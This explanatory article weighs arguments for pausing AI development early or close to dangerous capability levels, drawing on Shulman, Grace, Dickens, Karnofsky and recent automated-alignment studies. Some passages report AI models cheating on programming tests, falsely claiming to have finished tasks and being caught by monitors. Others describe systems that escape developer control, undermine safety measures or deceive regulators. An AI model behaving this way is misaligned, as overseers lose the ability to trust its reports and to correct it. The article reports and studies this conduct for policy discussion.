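# Pausing AI early or close to dangerous capability levels

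## What an AI pause is and why its timing is disputed

An AI pause is a deliberate stop to training or developing more capable AI systems, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A halt is a pause with no end date. Most people who propose either one believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and want to give safety research, regulation and diplomacy time to catch up. They disagree about when to stop. Some favour an early pause, which would begin as soon as anyone could arrange it. Others favour a late pause, which would begin only when AI systems come close to being able to do catastrophic harm.

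### What would stop, and who would stop it

The narrowest proposals apply only to the largest training runs, the long computations in which models learn from data. Many researchers treat the total amount of computation as a rough measure of how capable the finished model will be. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks from powerful technologies, describes a limit of this kind. Developers would have stopped training anything larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, while other AI research and existing products continued. *What's in a Pause?* (2023), by the policy researcher David Manheim, lists similar exclusions. Existing systems would remain available, academics could keep studying them, and safety research could continue as long as it did not involve building something dangerous.

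A fixed limit on computation weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. In *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) wrote that if research continues, people will eventually be able to train cutting-edge models on laptops, even if that takes decades. Broader proposals try to address this by covering research as well as training. In *We’re Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) described a pause on general improvements to AI capabilities, on building the hardware most useful for large training runs, and on algorithmic discoveries that would contribute significantly to those improvements.

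A pause could also apply to deployment, meaning the release of models to customers. A pause on deployment alone is much weaker, since a company can keep training stronger models in private. It may be enough to address the risk of criminals misusing a public model, but it does little about the risk of a system escaping from its developer during internal testing. Manheim proposed banning both the training and the deployment of large models that an international body had not reviewed.

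Pauses also differ in who takes part. In a unilateral pause, one company or country stops while others continue. A multilateral pause binds all the leading developers or states. Manheim thought only a multilateral agreement was worth discussing. He argued that nobody would believe a single company or country that announced a stop without assurances, and that stopping alone would probably do little to slow the race and would give the advantage to the least responsible competitors. Alexander found some agreement on what a multilateral pause would need. Governments would ban the most advanced models at home, track high-performance chips to enforce the ban, and refuse to export those chips to countries that did not join.

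The purpose of a pause partly determines how much international agreement it needs. *Deconfusing Pauses*, a forum post, distinguishes a moratorium that aims to prevent very advanced AI for the long term from measures that slow development to gain time. Ordinary regulation and economic pressure in a few countries might be enough to slow development, but a long-term moratorium would require cooperation between states on an unprecedented scale.

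### What counts as dangerous

A dangerous capability level is the point at which a system could cause or enable a catastrophe. Several abilities might bring a system to that level, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or spreading copies of itself beyond its developer's control. These abilities need not arrive together or in a fixed order, so people who seem to agree can mean different things by "close to dangerous".

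The capability level that people name most often is the automation of AI research. While humans do most of the work of designing new models, progress depends on how fast they can work. Once AI systems can do that work, each generation can help produce the next one sooner, and abilities that would have arrived years apart might arrive within months of each other. A developer could then have a much more powerful system before it understood the previous one. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman placed the threats of an AI takeover and of AI undermining nuclear deterrence at this same point.

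Automated research also matters to the timing question because a system that can do AI research can presumably do some safety research too. This makes the period just before the dangerous level look like a good time to pause and use the system for safety research. But Michael Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, replied that such a system would also speed up work on capabilities, and would probably be better at that because improvements in capability are easier to measure. Dickens framed the threshold as "human-level" AI, which is a looser marker than automated AI research, since a system might match people at programming and experiments well before it matched them at everything else.

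### The open letter and the 2023 debate

Public argument about timing grew quickly after the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March that has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange the pause quickly. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems and to limit the growth of computing power. The signatories agreed and wrote that this point was "now".

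The institute accepted in its answers to questions that the regulators, audits and tracking of computing power it wanted would take longer than six months to create. It hoped a pause would help "channel the political will" to create them.

In September 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a written debate on whether to push for a pause. It ran on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The list of contributions in the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* runs from calls for a global stop to a post titled "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire". Nearly all the participants thought AI dangerous, yet as Alexander reported the following month, they could not agree on what a pause meant, whether one could work, whether it would do good, or when it should begin and end. He sorted the positions into five:

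- A simple pause, in which AI companies stop for six months or some other fixed time.
- A surgical pause, also temporary, but timed for the period just before dangerous AI arrives.
- A regulatory pause, which lasts until governments have set up an agency able to vet advanced models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration vets medicines.
- A total stop, for those who expect AI systems to deceive regulators, or to be too dangerous even to test.
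- No pause, the position of Nora Belrose, who expected one to drive research into less careful countries and illegal laboratories.

Alexander could find nobody in the debate who would defend the simple pause, although many participants had signed the letter. One reason was that most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a six-month ban might change nothing. Another was the compute overhang, the unused computing power that builds up during a pause. Chips keep improving while training stops, so developers can use all the accumulated hardware at once when the pause ends. Capabilities then rise in one large jump instead of several small steps, with less chance to find faults along the way. A third reason was that the companies and countries most concerned about safety would be the most likely to comply, and therefore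 to fall behind.

The surgical pause was meant to keep the benefit of a simple pause but time it better. Safety researchers learn more from advanced models than from primitive ones, so a pause of a given length should come when models are as advanced as they can be without being dangerous. Its length should depend on the competition. In Alexander's example, the West is about to develop dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West should pause for 1.9999 years, using nearly all of its lead while staying ahead. Alexander acknowledged that nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous or how large the lead is. Supporters answered that one should be very conservative about both. That helps, but being conservative about the starting date means starting earlier, and with enough uncertainty a surgical pause begins to look like an early one.

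Katja Grace had listed this idea before September 2023, in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, among the reasons people give for not slowing down. The argument is that safety work may go best just before the risky system exists, so the right plan would be to get as close to it as possible and then stop.

### The two positions

Those who want a late pause assume that the world will tolerate only so much pausing. They want to save it for the period when each month of delay improves safety the most, when there will be better models to study and clearer evidence to show governments. Shulman, the best-known proponent of this view, argues that any willingness to pause will have far more effect later. He does not support voluntary pauses by AI companies, and sees a stronger case for binding international controls once the critical period is near. Supporters of a surgical pause also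 favor a late pause, as do many supporters of a conditional pause, which begins only when a stated test result or event occurs. A cautious enough condition, however, could start the pause much earlier.

Those who want an early pause doubt that anyone will be able to stop at the right moment. Grace and Dickens are among the main proponents of this view. Grace has argued that nobody can pause at a precise second of their choosing. Dickens made his case in July 2026, when leading AI companies were already discussing a coordinated slowdown. He expects that the commercial temptation to keep developing AI will be far stronger once it can replace much human labour. *Stop AI Now*, a LessWrong forum post, similarly argues that the head of an AI company may see that a model is dangerous and still be unable to stop, because competition leaves them no choice or because the system has already escaped.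 Many advocates of a halt also want to begin at once, but someone can support an early pause of a year or two without wanting a halt.

### Asking, starting and ending

The question "When should we pause?" combines three separate decisions: when to start asking for a pause, when the pause should start, and when it should end.

People can call for a pause well before they want it to start. In 2023, Manheim proposed that every country immediately pass laws banning models larger than GPT-4 that no international body had reviewed, with the ban taking effect only in 2025. He wanted the laws passed quickly because agreement on the risks might otherwise come too late for anyone to build the means of responding to them. Someone who wants a late pause can accept all of this. If a treaty takes years to negotiate, campaigning for it has to begin years before the date on which it should take effect, whatever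 that date is. Slow diplomacy is therefore a reason to campaign early, but it supports starting the pause early only with a further premise, such as that governments will not commit in advance to stopping at a later date, or that the date will come before they can act.

Proposals also differ on when a pause should end. The 2023 letter called for at least six months. A surgical pause could last only until a competitor got close. Under Karnofsky's scheme, developers would end the pause once they could see how to go some distance further with negligible catastrophic risk, and would pause again before going beyond that. He thought this sequence of small advances and renewed pauses might reasonably last for decades. The Future of Life Institute later moved towards an open-ended condition. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of September 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence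 until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

How long people expect or want a pause to last affects when they think it should start. Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that a pause might be hard to control once it had begun and could last far longer than its planners intended. Anyone who fears this has a reason to delay a pause, wherever the dangerous capability level lies. Someone who wants AI development to stop for decades gains less from timing the start precisely, because the pause would cover the dangerous period anyway if it held.

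### A lead and political will

Supporters of a late pause argue that it saves something scarce, but they mean two different things by this. One is the front-runner's lead, or how many months it is ahead of the next developer. Suppose a company is twenty-four months ahead and pauses alone for six. If its competitor keeps the same pace, the lead shrinks to eighteen months, and the company can pause for at most eighteen more without losing first place. Pausing early therefore leaves it less time to pause near the dangerous level. A single company could save its lead for a late pause without any treaty, and Alexander noted that OpenAI and an earlier incarnation of DeepMind had promised something like this, "with varying levels of believability".

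This reasoning applies mainly to a unilateral pause. If all the leading developers stop together, nobody catches up by training, and an early pause need not use up anyone's lead. Dickens made the same distinction when discussing the argument about using up a lead. Some cases fall in between. If every American company paused and Chinese companies did not, the American companies would keep their places relative to one another, but the United States would use up its lead over China. Even under a worldwide ban on training, a country that was behind could use the time to build chip factories, unless the agreement also covered hardware.

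The other scarce resource is political will, the readiness of governments and the public to accept a pause and its drawbacks. It matters at least as much for a multilateral pause as for a unilateral one, since a treaty must win and keep the consent of many governments. Political will is also much harder to measure than a lead. A company that pauses alone for six months while its rivals continue loses about six months of its lead, but a six-month government pause might either exhaust voters' patience or create the inspectors, legal powers and habit of cooperation that make a second pause easier. People who say there is only one chance to pause are often thinking of political will and assuming that a pause uses it up, as it does a lead.

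## The argument for waiting until danger is near

Carl Shulman set out the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He had not signed the 2023 open letter, although he supported a later statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear weapons and pandemics. His main question about any pause was what would happen during it, because a pause helps only through the work that safety researchers, regulators and diplomats do in that time. He thought they could achieve far more in six months if the pause came later.

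### What extra months are worth

Shulman favors waiting because he expects AI progress to speed up once AI systems can automate AI research. A system that capable might break into the servers it runs on and undermine its developer's safety measures. The developer might have only two months to finish certain safety work, and Shulman argued that having six months or two years instead could make an enormous difference.

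He compares these periods because four extra months would triple the time available if the dangerous period lasted two months, but would add only about 8 percent if it lasted four years.

Shulman's point is strongest for research that needs a nearly dangerous system in the laboratory. Nobody can test whether a particular system is deceiving its developer until that system exists, so an extra month for such tests is more useful when dangerous capabilities are near than years earlier. Other work takes about as long whenever it starts. In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that adequate information security, which a developer needs to stop thieves from copying its models, could take years to build up. A developer gains as much from doing four months of that work early as from doing it at the last minute.

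### Political momentum and less careful rivals

Shulman also expects governments to be readier to act once there is clear evidence of what AI can do. If he is right, each month of a late pause would achieve more, and governments would agree to a longer one. This assumes that governments that have not paused early will be willing to pause later, which many supporters of an early pause doubt. The best evidence would also appear at about the same time as the danger, so governments would have to act very quickly.

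Shulman also objected that some companies and countries might not pause. The heads of several leading AI companies signed the statement on extinction but not the letter asking for a pause. If only those companies paused, he said, the companies least concerned about the risks would gain influence. He made the same argument about countries. The United States and its allies led in making advanced chips, and the letter asked for a stop to training large models but not to building chip factories or server farms. Countries that ignored the pause could have used the time to catch up.

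The harm from this would come later, when the leading developer most needed time. Shulman described three ways in which the period of fastest progress might go:

- The best would be an international deal that controlled the pace of progress while AI was automating AI research.
- The next best would be a race between large international blocs in which the leader was well ahead. It could then afford to take six months over safety instead of two, or perhaps a year or more.
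- The worst would be a very close race between companies.

An early voluntary pause, in his view, would make a close race more likely without clearly making the international deal easier to reach.

He thought a six-month pause was probably harmful. Even if it did some good, he would have ranked it low among the things to ask of governments, because it would annoy many people for a fairly small gain in safety. He preferred to put political effort into alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and into giving governments the ability to supervise AI companies. He also welcomed a US executive order, then in force, that required developers to report on the training of powerful new models. Such reporting slowed progress little and left a later pause possible.

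### Whether the argument covers an international pause

In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman said he "might have a different view" of a binding international agreement backed by all the great powers, which he called "much more suitable". Some pause campaigners have since claimed that he objected only to unilateral pauses, citing a private message from him. Others have replied by quoting the interview, where he says that any willingness to pause would have more effect later.

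The transcript gives each side some support. His worry about careless rivals gaining ground applies only when some developers keep going, so a binding agreement would remove most of it. But his claim that a month of pausing is worth more later applies even to a worldwide pause, and the international deal he ranked best would operate during the period of fastest progress. He was clearly open to a binding agreement, but in the interview he never endorsed starting one early.

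The distinction matters because campaigners rarely ask for a unilateral pause. *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) is a satirical dialogue in which a supporter proposes a pause by both the United States and China, while an opponent keeps attacking a pause by the United States alone. The supporter quotes real campaigners. PauseAI, which the dialogue describes as the biggest AI activist group, says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty" that China would also sign. David Krueger, who gave the keynote speech at a recent round of protests, proposed that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. For these proposals, the question is whether a worldwide pause would achieve more if it started later.

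### A pause that begins with a test result

Many who want to wait favour a conditional pause. One contributor to the 2023 debate, whose pseudonym *Pause For Thought* gives as AnonResearcherAtMajorAILab, made a detailed case for one. The researcher proposed that regulators require a developer to stop improving a system once it reached a certain level of risk in standard tests, with some margin for error. The developer could continue only after producing enough evidence that the risk would not materialise.

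The researcher's example was a test of whether a system could copy itself and keep running without human help. ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, had broken that ability into smaller tasks. Developers might have to pause when a model could do 80 percent of the tasks with 80 percent reliability. A more cautious regulator could set the limit at ten tasks passed. The approach depends on tests detecting the danger in time, and the researcher thought a low enough limit would make the chance of missing it tiny.

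The essay compared this with an immediate ban on models above a fixed size. The researcher expected a conditional pause to have several advantages:

- Safety researchers would have stronger models to study while development was at a standstill, which the researcher thought would be a huge help to many kinds of alignment work.
- The pause would probably last longer, because people would by then have seen clearer evidence of risk. The researcher was very uncertain about this.
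- Companies and governments would have had more practice in using powerful models, and would have observed some of the harms directly instead of guessing at them.
- More people would support it. Most can accept the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and can then argue about which systems count. A conditional rule also asks nobody to give up something they are already doing.

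The researcher admitted that an immediate ban was easier to explain to the public and harder for companies to evade. The prediction about the pause's length is also weaker than it looks, because the commercial temptation to continue would grow along with the evidence of danger. The researcher's argument holds only if fear grows faster than that temptation.

### The worry about a partial pause

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky wrote that if everyone had shared his view of the risks, the world would have paused immediately. But not everyone did, and he hesitated to campaign for a pause because he worried that people who asked for a full one would get only a partial one.

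He described several ways this might happen. Some countries might ban further development while researchers moved to others that had not. A government might ban large training runs but leave companies free to improve their training methods, buy more chips and refine existing models. A law might have so many loopholes that compliance was effectively voluntary, in which case the people most worried about AI would leave the field and the least worried would race ahead. Or governments might regulate the wrong thing, such as by restricting the release of models but not their training.

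Karnofsky was particularly concerned about how a weak pause might end. Developers could find a way to scale up that the ban did not technically cover, or governments could accept safety measures that looked good but were inadequate. The public might decide that the campaigners had "cried wolf". Progress could then be much faster, and the international race more intense, than if nobody had paused.

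He did not reject every incomplete pause. He thought it would probably be good if the US Congress banned training runs larger than any existing ones until scientists had a convincing way to limit the risks, even if enforcement was weak at first, other countries had not joined, and chips and training methods kept improving. His reason was that such a law would show the rest of the world how seriously the United States took the danger. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement.

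These two examples have much the same gaps in coverage, but they differ in how much political support they have and how long they are likely to last. Karnofsky's worry is therefore a reason to build support before asking for a pause, but not always a reason to wait for more capable AI. A late pause could also be partial, especially if governments had to write the rules in a hurry.

In the meantime, Karnofsky favoured responsible scaling policies, in which a company states in advance which test results would require it to stop unless it had adequate protections. He hoped that people who thought the risks were distant, manageable or less important than competition with other countries could all accept this kind of pause. He disclosed in the essay that he is married to the president of the AI company Anthropic and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

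### How a compute overhang would arise

The sudden acceleration that Karnofsky feared is closely related to compute overhang. Unused hardware would build up during a pause, and so would better training methods, which *Pause For Thought* also counts as a source of progress. Researchers could keep developing these methods on smaller models, though perhaps slightly more slowly because they would have fewer large models to test their ideas on. When the pause ended, developers would rush to use the new hardware and methods together.

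If the price of computing power halves and training methods become four times as efficient during a two-year pause, a developer with the same budget can then carry out a training run with eight times as much effective compute. Without the pause, developers would probably have built models at two and four times the original scale first, and found some of their faults while the models were still fairly simple.

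In this example the developers end up no further ahead than they would have been without a pause. The pause replaces a series of smaller steps with one sudden jump, but it also gives everyone two years to prepare. The overhang makes the pause worse than no pause only if the jump does more harm than the preparation does good.

The size of the jump also depends on the rules of the pause. Karnofsky's ideal pause would have covered hardware and training methods as well as training runs, leaving much less to accumulate. Companies buy chips because they expect to use them, so a pause expected to last years would probably reduce orders, whereas a six-month pause would hardly affect them. Regulators could also raise the permitted size of training runs in stages when the pause ended. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, expected this to be difficult. She argued that if other countries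 had kept working and were catching up, political pressure would build to lift the restrictions as soon as possible.

The anonymous researcher thought that overhang was a smaller problem for a conditional pause, partly because AI progress would be slower by the time the pause began. This is hard to reconcile with Shulman's argument that progress is fastest just before the dangerous level. If AI systems are doing much of the research by then, and the rules still allow research on training methods, each month of a late pause could add more to the overhang than a month of an early one. The researcher's other reason was that a late pause would have wider support, so regulators could enforce it on all the important developers. This is compatible with Shulman's view, but it depends on the support appearing.

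One clear advantage of waiting is that safety researchers will have examined a series of models up to just below the dangerous level, provided developers have used new hardware as it arrived. After an early pause, developers could go in one jump from a fairly harmless model to a dangerous one, with none in between to study. But a jump of the same size from just below the dangerous level would take them much further past it, so a late pause needs a stricter plan for how it will end.

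### Whether stronger AI makes a pause more productive

Those who favour waiting expect advanced models to help safety researchers in two ways, as systems to study and as assistants. Belrose supported the first point by saying that researchers had to rely on theory before capable language models existed, and that their theories led to dead ends that still confuse the field. Daniel Filan, another participant, replied that some of the early theoretical work had been right and had anticipated the direction of current research, and the two did not settle the question.

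Even if Belrose was right, her argument shows only that researchers need good models, not that they need better ones than they already have. In 2023, Karnofsky thought people could "already learn a huge amount" by studying the strongest models of that time. The benefit of waiting is what researchers could learn from the next models but not from the current ones.

In August 2026 an Anthropic study provided direct evidence on using AI systems as assistants. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated alignment researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known faults to correct in much smaller models. The faults included deception, flattery, invented facts and obedience to disguised harmful requests.

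For each fault, four AI agents first surveyed existing research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it, and submitted its code to an automated monitor for approval. The agent then spent about 30 minutes training the small model on a single high-end chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

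The score measured how much of the remaining room for improvement a method had closed:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60 to 80 on a test scored out of 100 would have closed half the gap. The agents worked on three to five tests for each fault, and the researchers combined the results using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if even one test shows no improvement. The researchers disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept back one test that the agents never saw.

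The highest-ranked method improved the model's result on the unseen test for all ten faults. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the fault in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with people. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

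The researchers acknowledged that the comparison was unequal. The people had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the best automated method was selected from about 150. Picking the highest of many noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is. The scoring was also harsh on single attempts, because an idea that helped on most tests scored zero if it failed to help on even one. On three of the seven faults, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero.

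The agents' cost may matter more for a pause than the result of the contest. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers paid the people $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips they used to train the models, while one person's eight hours would cost $1,200. A laboratory could run many such searches during a pause of a few months.

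These results support the claim that AI can make paused time more productive. They give less support to waiting, because Anthropic had already built the model that did the work. If governments had begun a pause in August 2026, safety researchers could have used that model from the first day. Supporters of delaying a pause further would have to show that the next generation of models would help much more, and that this extra help would be worth the extra danger.

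### Safety work that is hard to check

Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had reliable tests, and they warned that their findings might not apply elsewhere. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute explained why the rest of the field could be much harder. They examined a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe, and humans hand over more of the research each time.

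Experts can readily check the answers to some research tasks, such as a mathematical proof or the code for an experiment. On other tasks, experts disagree about what a good answer looks like, and their judgement is often wrong in consistent ways. Bowkis and colleagues argued that safety research contains more of these uncertain tasks than capabilities research. A developer can measure whether a model has become better at programming and adjust its training accordingly, but it cannot safely release a very powerful system to see whether it turns against people. Researchers have to use indirect tests and then decide how much those tests reveal about the real danger.

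They also have to combine evidence from many tests, which is easy to do badly. Suppose each of three tests would miss a deceptive system 10 percent of the time. If the tests fail independently, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases. If they always fail on the same systems, all three will miss it once in ten. A team that wrongly assumed the tests were independent would underestimate the chance of missing the system by a factor of a hundred, even though it had judged each test correctly.

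Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expected an AI's errors to be harder to find. Developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, which tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Copies of one model are also likely to repeat each other's errors. Some mistakes would be unlike any a human would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model being examined that it was in a test.

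Most of this is argument rather than measurement, and the paper concedes that people can still catch many of today's errors fairly easily. But it cites troubling figures from the companies' own reports. When the task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on programming tests 45 percent of the time, and in 29 percent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. Misbehaviour was rarer in the Anthropic experiments, where monitoring found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the agents in those experiments had achievable tasks, automatic scoring and a monitor that read their code before it ran.

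Shulman suggested a partial answer in his interview with 80,000 Hours, while discussing how rival countries might come to trust each other's AI. Checking an argument can be easier than finding it, so a weaker but trusted system might cross-examine a stronger one and catch it lying. Researchers have proposed formal versions of this, such as debates between AI systems that a human judges. Bowkis and colleagues doubted that existing methods would be enough, because none has a good way to combine many pieces of related evidence.

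A pause would ease part of this problem, since nobody would have to release the next system while its safety was still in doubt. But governments would have to rely on the same uncertain judgements to decide when to end the pause. If AI assistants quickly corrected every fault researchers could measure, governments might conclude that the work was complete and restart development too soon.

### Faster capabilities and secret research

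The paper by Bowkis and colleagues gives some support to Michael Dickens's objection, in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, that such assistants would speed up capabilities more than safety. How much this imbalance matters depends on what the pause covers. If the rules ban capabilities research and everyone obeys, the imbalance does no harm during the pause. Before the pause, however, faster capabilities research leaves less time to arrange one. If the rules allow work on training methods, the imbalance also adds to the overhang.

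Dickens also worried about people who would not obey a pause. Governments have a reasonable chance of noticing AI research that needs a large team of experts, but secret research becomes much harder to catch if someone can do it in a garage with the help of the latest model. Each training run in the Anthropic experiments took about half an hour on one chip, which gives some idea of how small a useful project can be. Those runs only adjusted existing small models, though, and a secret laboratory would still need a great deal of computing power to train a new leading model from scratch. Inspectors could still look for large data centres, but they would have far less chance of finding people who used a few chips to make an existing model more dangerous. That existing model would also be more capable if the pause began later.

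## The argument for pausing as soon as possible

A plan for a late pause assumes that someone will be able to start it at roughly the right time. Katja Grace of AI Impacts questioned this in a short essay in 2026. She listed four reasons people give for pausing later, and answered each with a claim she thought at least as likely to be true:

- Some people want to pause at the last possible moment, when safety researchers will have the most advanced AI to work with. Grace replied that nobody can stop AI development instantly, so it would keep getting more dangerous while governments and companies tried to stop it.
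- Some think there is a limited amount of willingness to pause, enough for perhaps a few months, and want to save it. Grace thought a first pause would make a second much more likely. It would leave behind the machinery for another, and would persuade people who now withhold their support because they think a pause is impossible. She also argued that nobody should be attempting something so important for the first time when it matters most.
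- Some fear a public backlash if AI development stops and no disaster follows. Grace thought the public already hates AI but feels powerless, because people believe that nobody can stop technological progress. Seeing institutions change its course would make them more active.
- Some say that the models are not dangerous yet. Grace replied that some already seem somewhat dangerous and that nobody can tell how dangerous the new ones are. By the time people are confident, it will be very late to start work on a pause.

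Grace offered little evidence for these claims. Critics also complained that "pause now" could mean many different policies. One reader answered that the essay works best as a challenge to people who would support some sort of pause later to give a good reason not to start that pause now.

Another reader added an argument about enforcement. If a worldwide pause begins far below the dangerous capability level, inspectors have time to find a secret laboratory before it reaches that level. If the pause begins just below it, a single violation could be enough to reach it. This gives governments a reason to pause early even if they know exactly which level is dangerous.

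### How far AI could advance during negotiations

*Stop AI Now* compares AI development to a runaway train heading for a cliff that nobody can see, and points out that a train does not stop as soon as the driver brakes. Before a worldwide pause took effect, the US government would have to decide to stop and open talks with China and perhaps a few other countries, those countries would have to agree on how to stop, and the rest of the world would have to join them. One supporter of Grace's position expected the first round of talks to fail and any eventual agreement to take effect only two years after the negotiations.

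A simple calculation shows how much such delays could matter. One common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months and a pause takes *T* months to arrange, then by the time the pause begins the horizon will have grown by a factor of

2^(T/d)

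If an agreement takes 24 months to negotiate and the horizon doubles every four months, as several recent estimates suggest, the horizon will grow 64-fold in that time. If it doubles every seven months, roughly the average from 2019 to 2025, it will grow about 11-fold. If a model could do two days' work when the talks opened, its successor at the end could do about six months' work at the faster pace, or about a month's work at the slower one.

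Suppose models become dangerous when they can do a month's work (160 hours). To stop at that point, governments would have to open talks when models could do only 2.5 hours' work at the faster pace, or 15 hours' work at the slower one. A model with a horizon of 2.5 hours would hardly seem close to dangerous, so governments would have to start talks before there was much evidence of danger to show the negotiators.

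These figures are only illustrative. A 64-fold increase in task length does not make a model 64 times as dangerous, and nobody knows which time horizon, if any, marks the dangerous level. The doubling time could also shorten during the talks if AI systems took over more of the research, or lengthen if developers ran short of chips or money.

Past treaties suggest that 24 months is optimistic:

| Agreement | Talks began | Signed | In force | Approximate months in total |
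|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 25 |
| SALT I (US and Soviet missiles) | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 35 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 55 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (nuclear tests) | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 60 |
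| INF Treaty (US and Soviet medium-range missiles) | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 79 |

Only the Montreal Protocol came close to 24 months. Its negotiators built on a more general 1985 convention, and its first production limits did not apply until July 1989. None of these totals includes the campaigning before the talks.

But most of these negotiators had no deadline, and those who worked on the test ban moved quickly at the end. After almost five years of intermittent talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a final text in less than two weeks in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. They did it partly by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree on inspections. Governments might agree on an AI treaty just as quickly if they had already done most of the preparation. But leaving out whatever was hardest to inspect would be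 riskier with AI, since that might include research on better training methods.

### Why a pause could become harder to arrange

The stopping-distance calculation treats the time needed to arrange a pause as fixed. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Michael Dickens argued that arranging one would get harder as AI improved. Once AI could do most jobs at least as well as skilled humans, he argued, it would be so valuable that companies would lobby much harder against a pause, and secret research would be harder to catch.

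Dickens also worried about how company leaders would make the decision. A company that pauses alone is certain to give up most of its potential profit, and a competitor may build the dangerous system anyway. The harm from continuing might be far greater, but it is uncertain. Dickens did not believe that anyone could weigh these risks rationally under so much pressure to think that the next model would be safe. Plans for a unilateral pause at the last minute leave the decision to these leaders. A conditional pause avoids part of this problem if an outside regulator decides whether the condition has been met.

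Finally, Dickens argued that the economy and society might change beyond recognition if AI could replace human workers at lower cost and companies could copy it as often as they liked. He thought it risky to wait for that to happen and assume that a plan made beforehand would still work. One reader of Grace's essay suggested, for example, that AI could flood the internet with well-written articles against a pause.

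Dickens also offered a counterargument. He wrote that the public already dislikes AI and will dislike it much more if it takes people's jobs. Unemployment might create enough political will to outweigh the commercial pressure, and he hoped it would.

Voters' anger over job losses can help a late pause if AI takes many jobs well before it becomes dangerous, because they will then have time to demand one. But Dickens noted that recent models had improved more at mathematics and programming than at writing or philosophy. If that continues, AI may automate much of AI research while most other workers still have their jobs, and voters' anger could come too late.

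He added in a footnote that by the time governments have agreed on a pause and worked out the rules, "as soon as possible" may already mean "at human level". Both sides could then pause at the same point. Waiting until AI is near human level to start arranging a pause would delay it further.

### Why there may be no agreed sign of danger

Grace's claim that confidence will come too late has a long history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known version of it in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match humans across all kinds of thinking. Yudkowsky was answering people who wanted to wait for signs that AGI was close before working to make it safe. His argument also applies to people who want to wait for such signs before pausing, though he was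 not discussing a pause.

He began with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Groups of three students filled out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of the eight groups, nobody reacted or reported it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 percent. People were trying to look calm while watching others do the same.

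A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but people can leave without feeling foolish when it sounds, because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it. Yudkowsky argued that AI would produce plenty of warning signs but nothing that works like a fire alarm. Whatever a new system can do, someone can argue that the task was easier than people had thought. He largely saw Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world chess champion this way himself, since the computer's methods had little use outside chess.

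Yudkowsky also gave examples of experts who failed to see breakthroughs coming in their own fields. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. AI researchers' forecasts were no more reliable. When Grace and others surveyed them, one group gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans within 44 years. Another group was asked a similar question about every occupation and gave a 50 percent chance within 121 years. A reader of the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that the second group had first answered questions about particular occupations, which may have pushed its final answer later.

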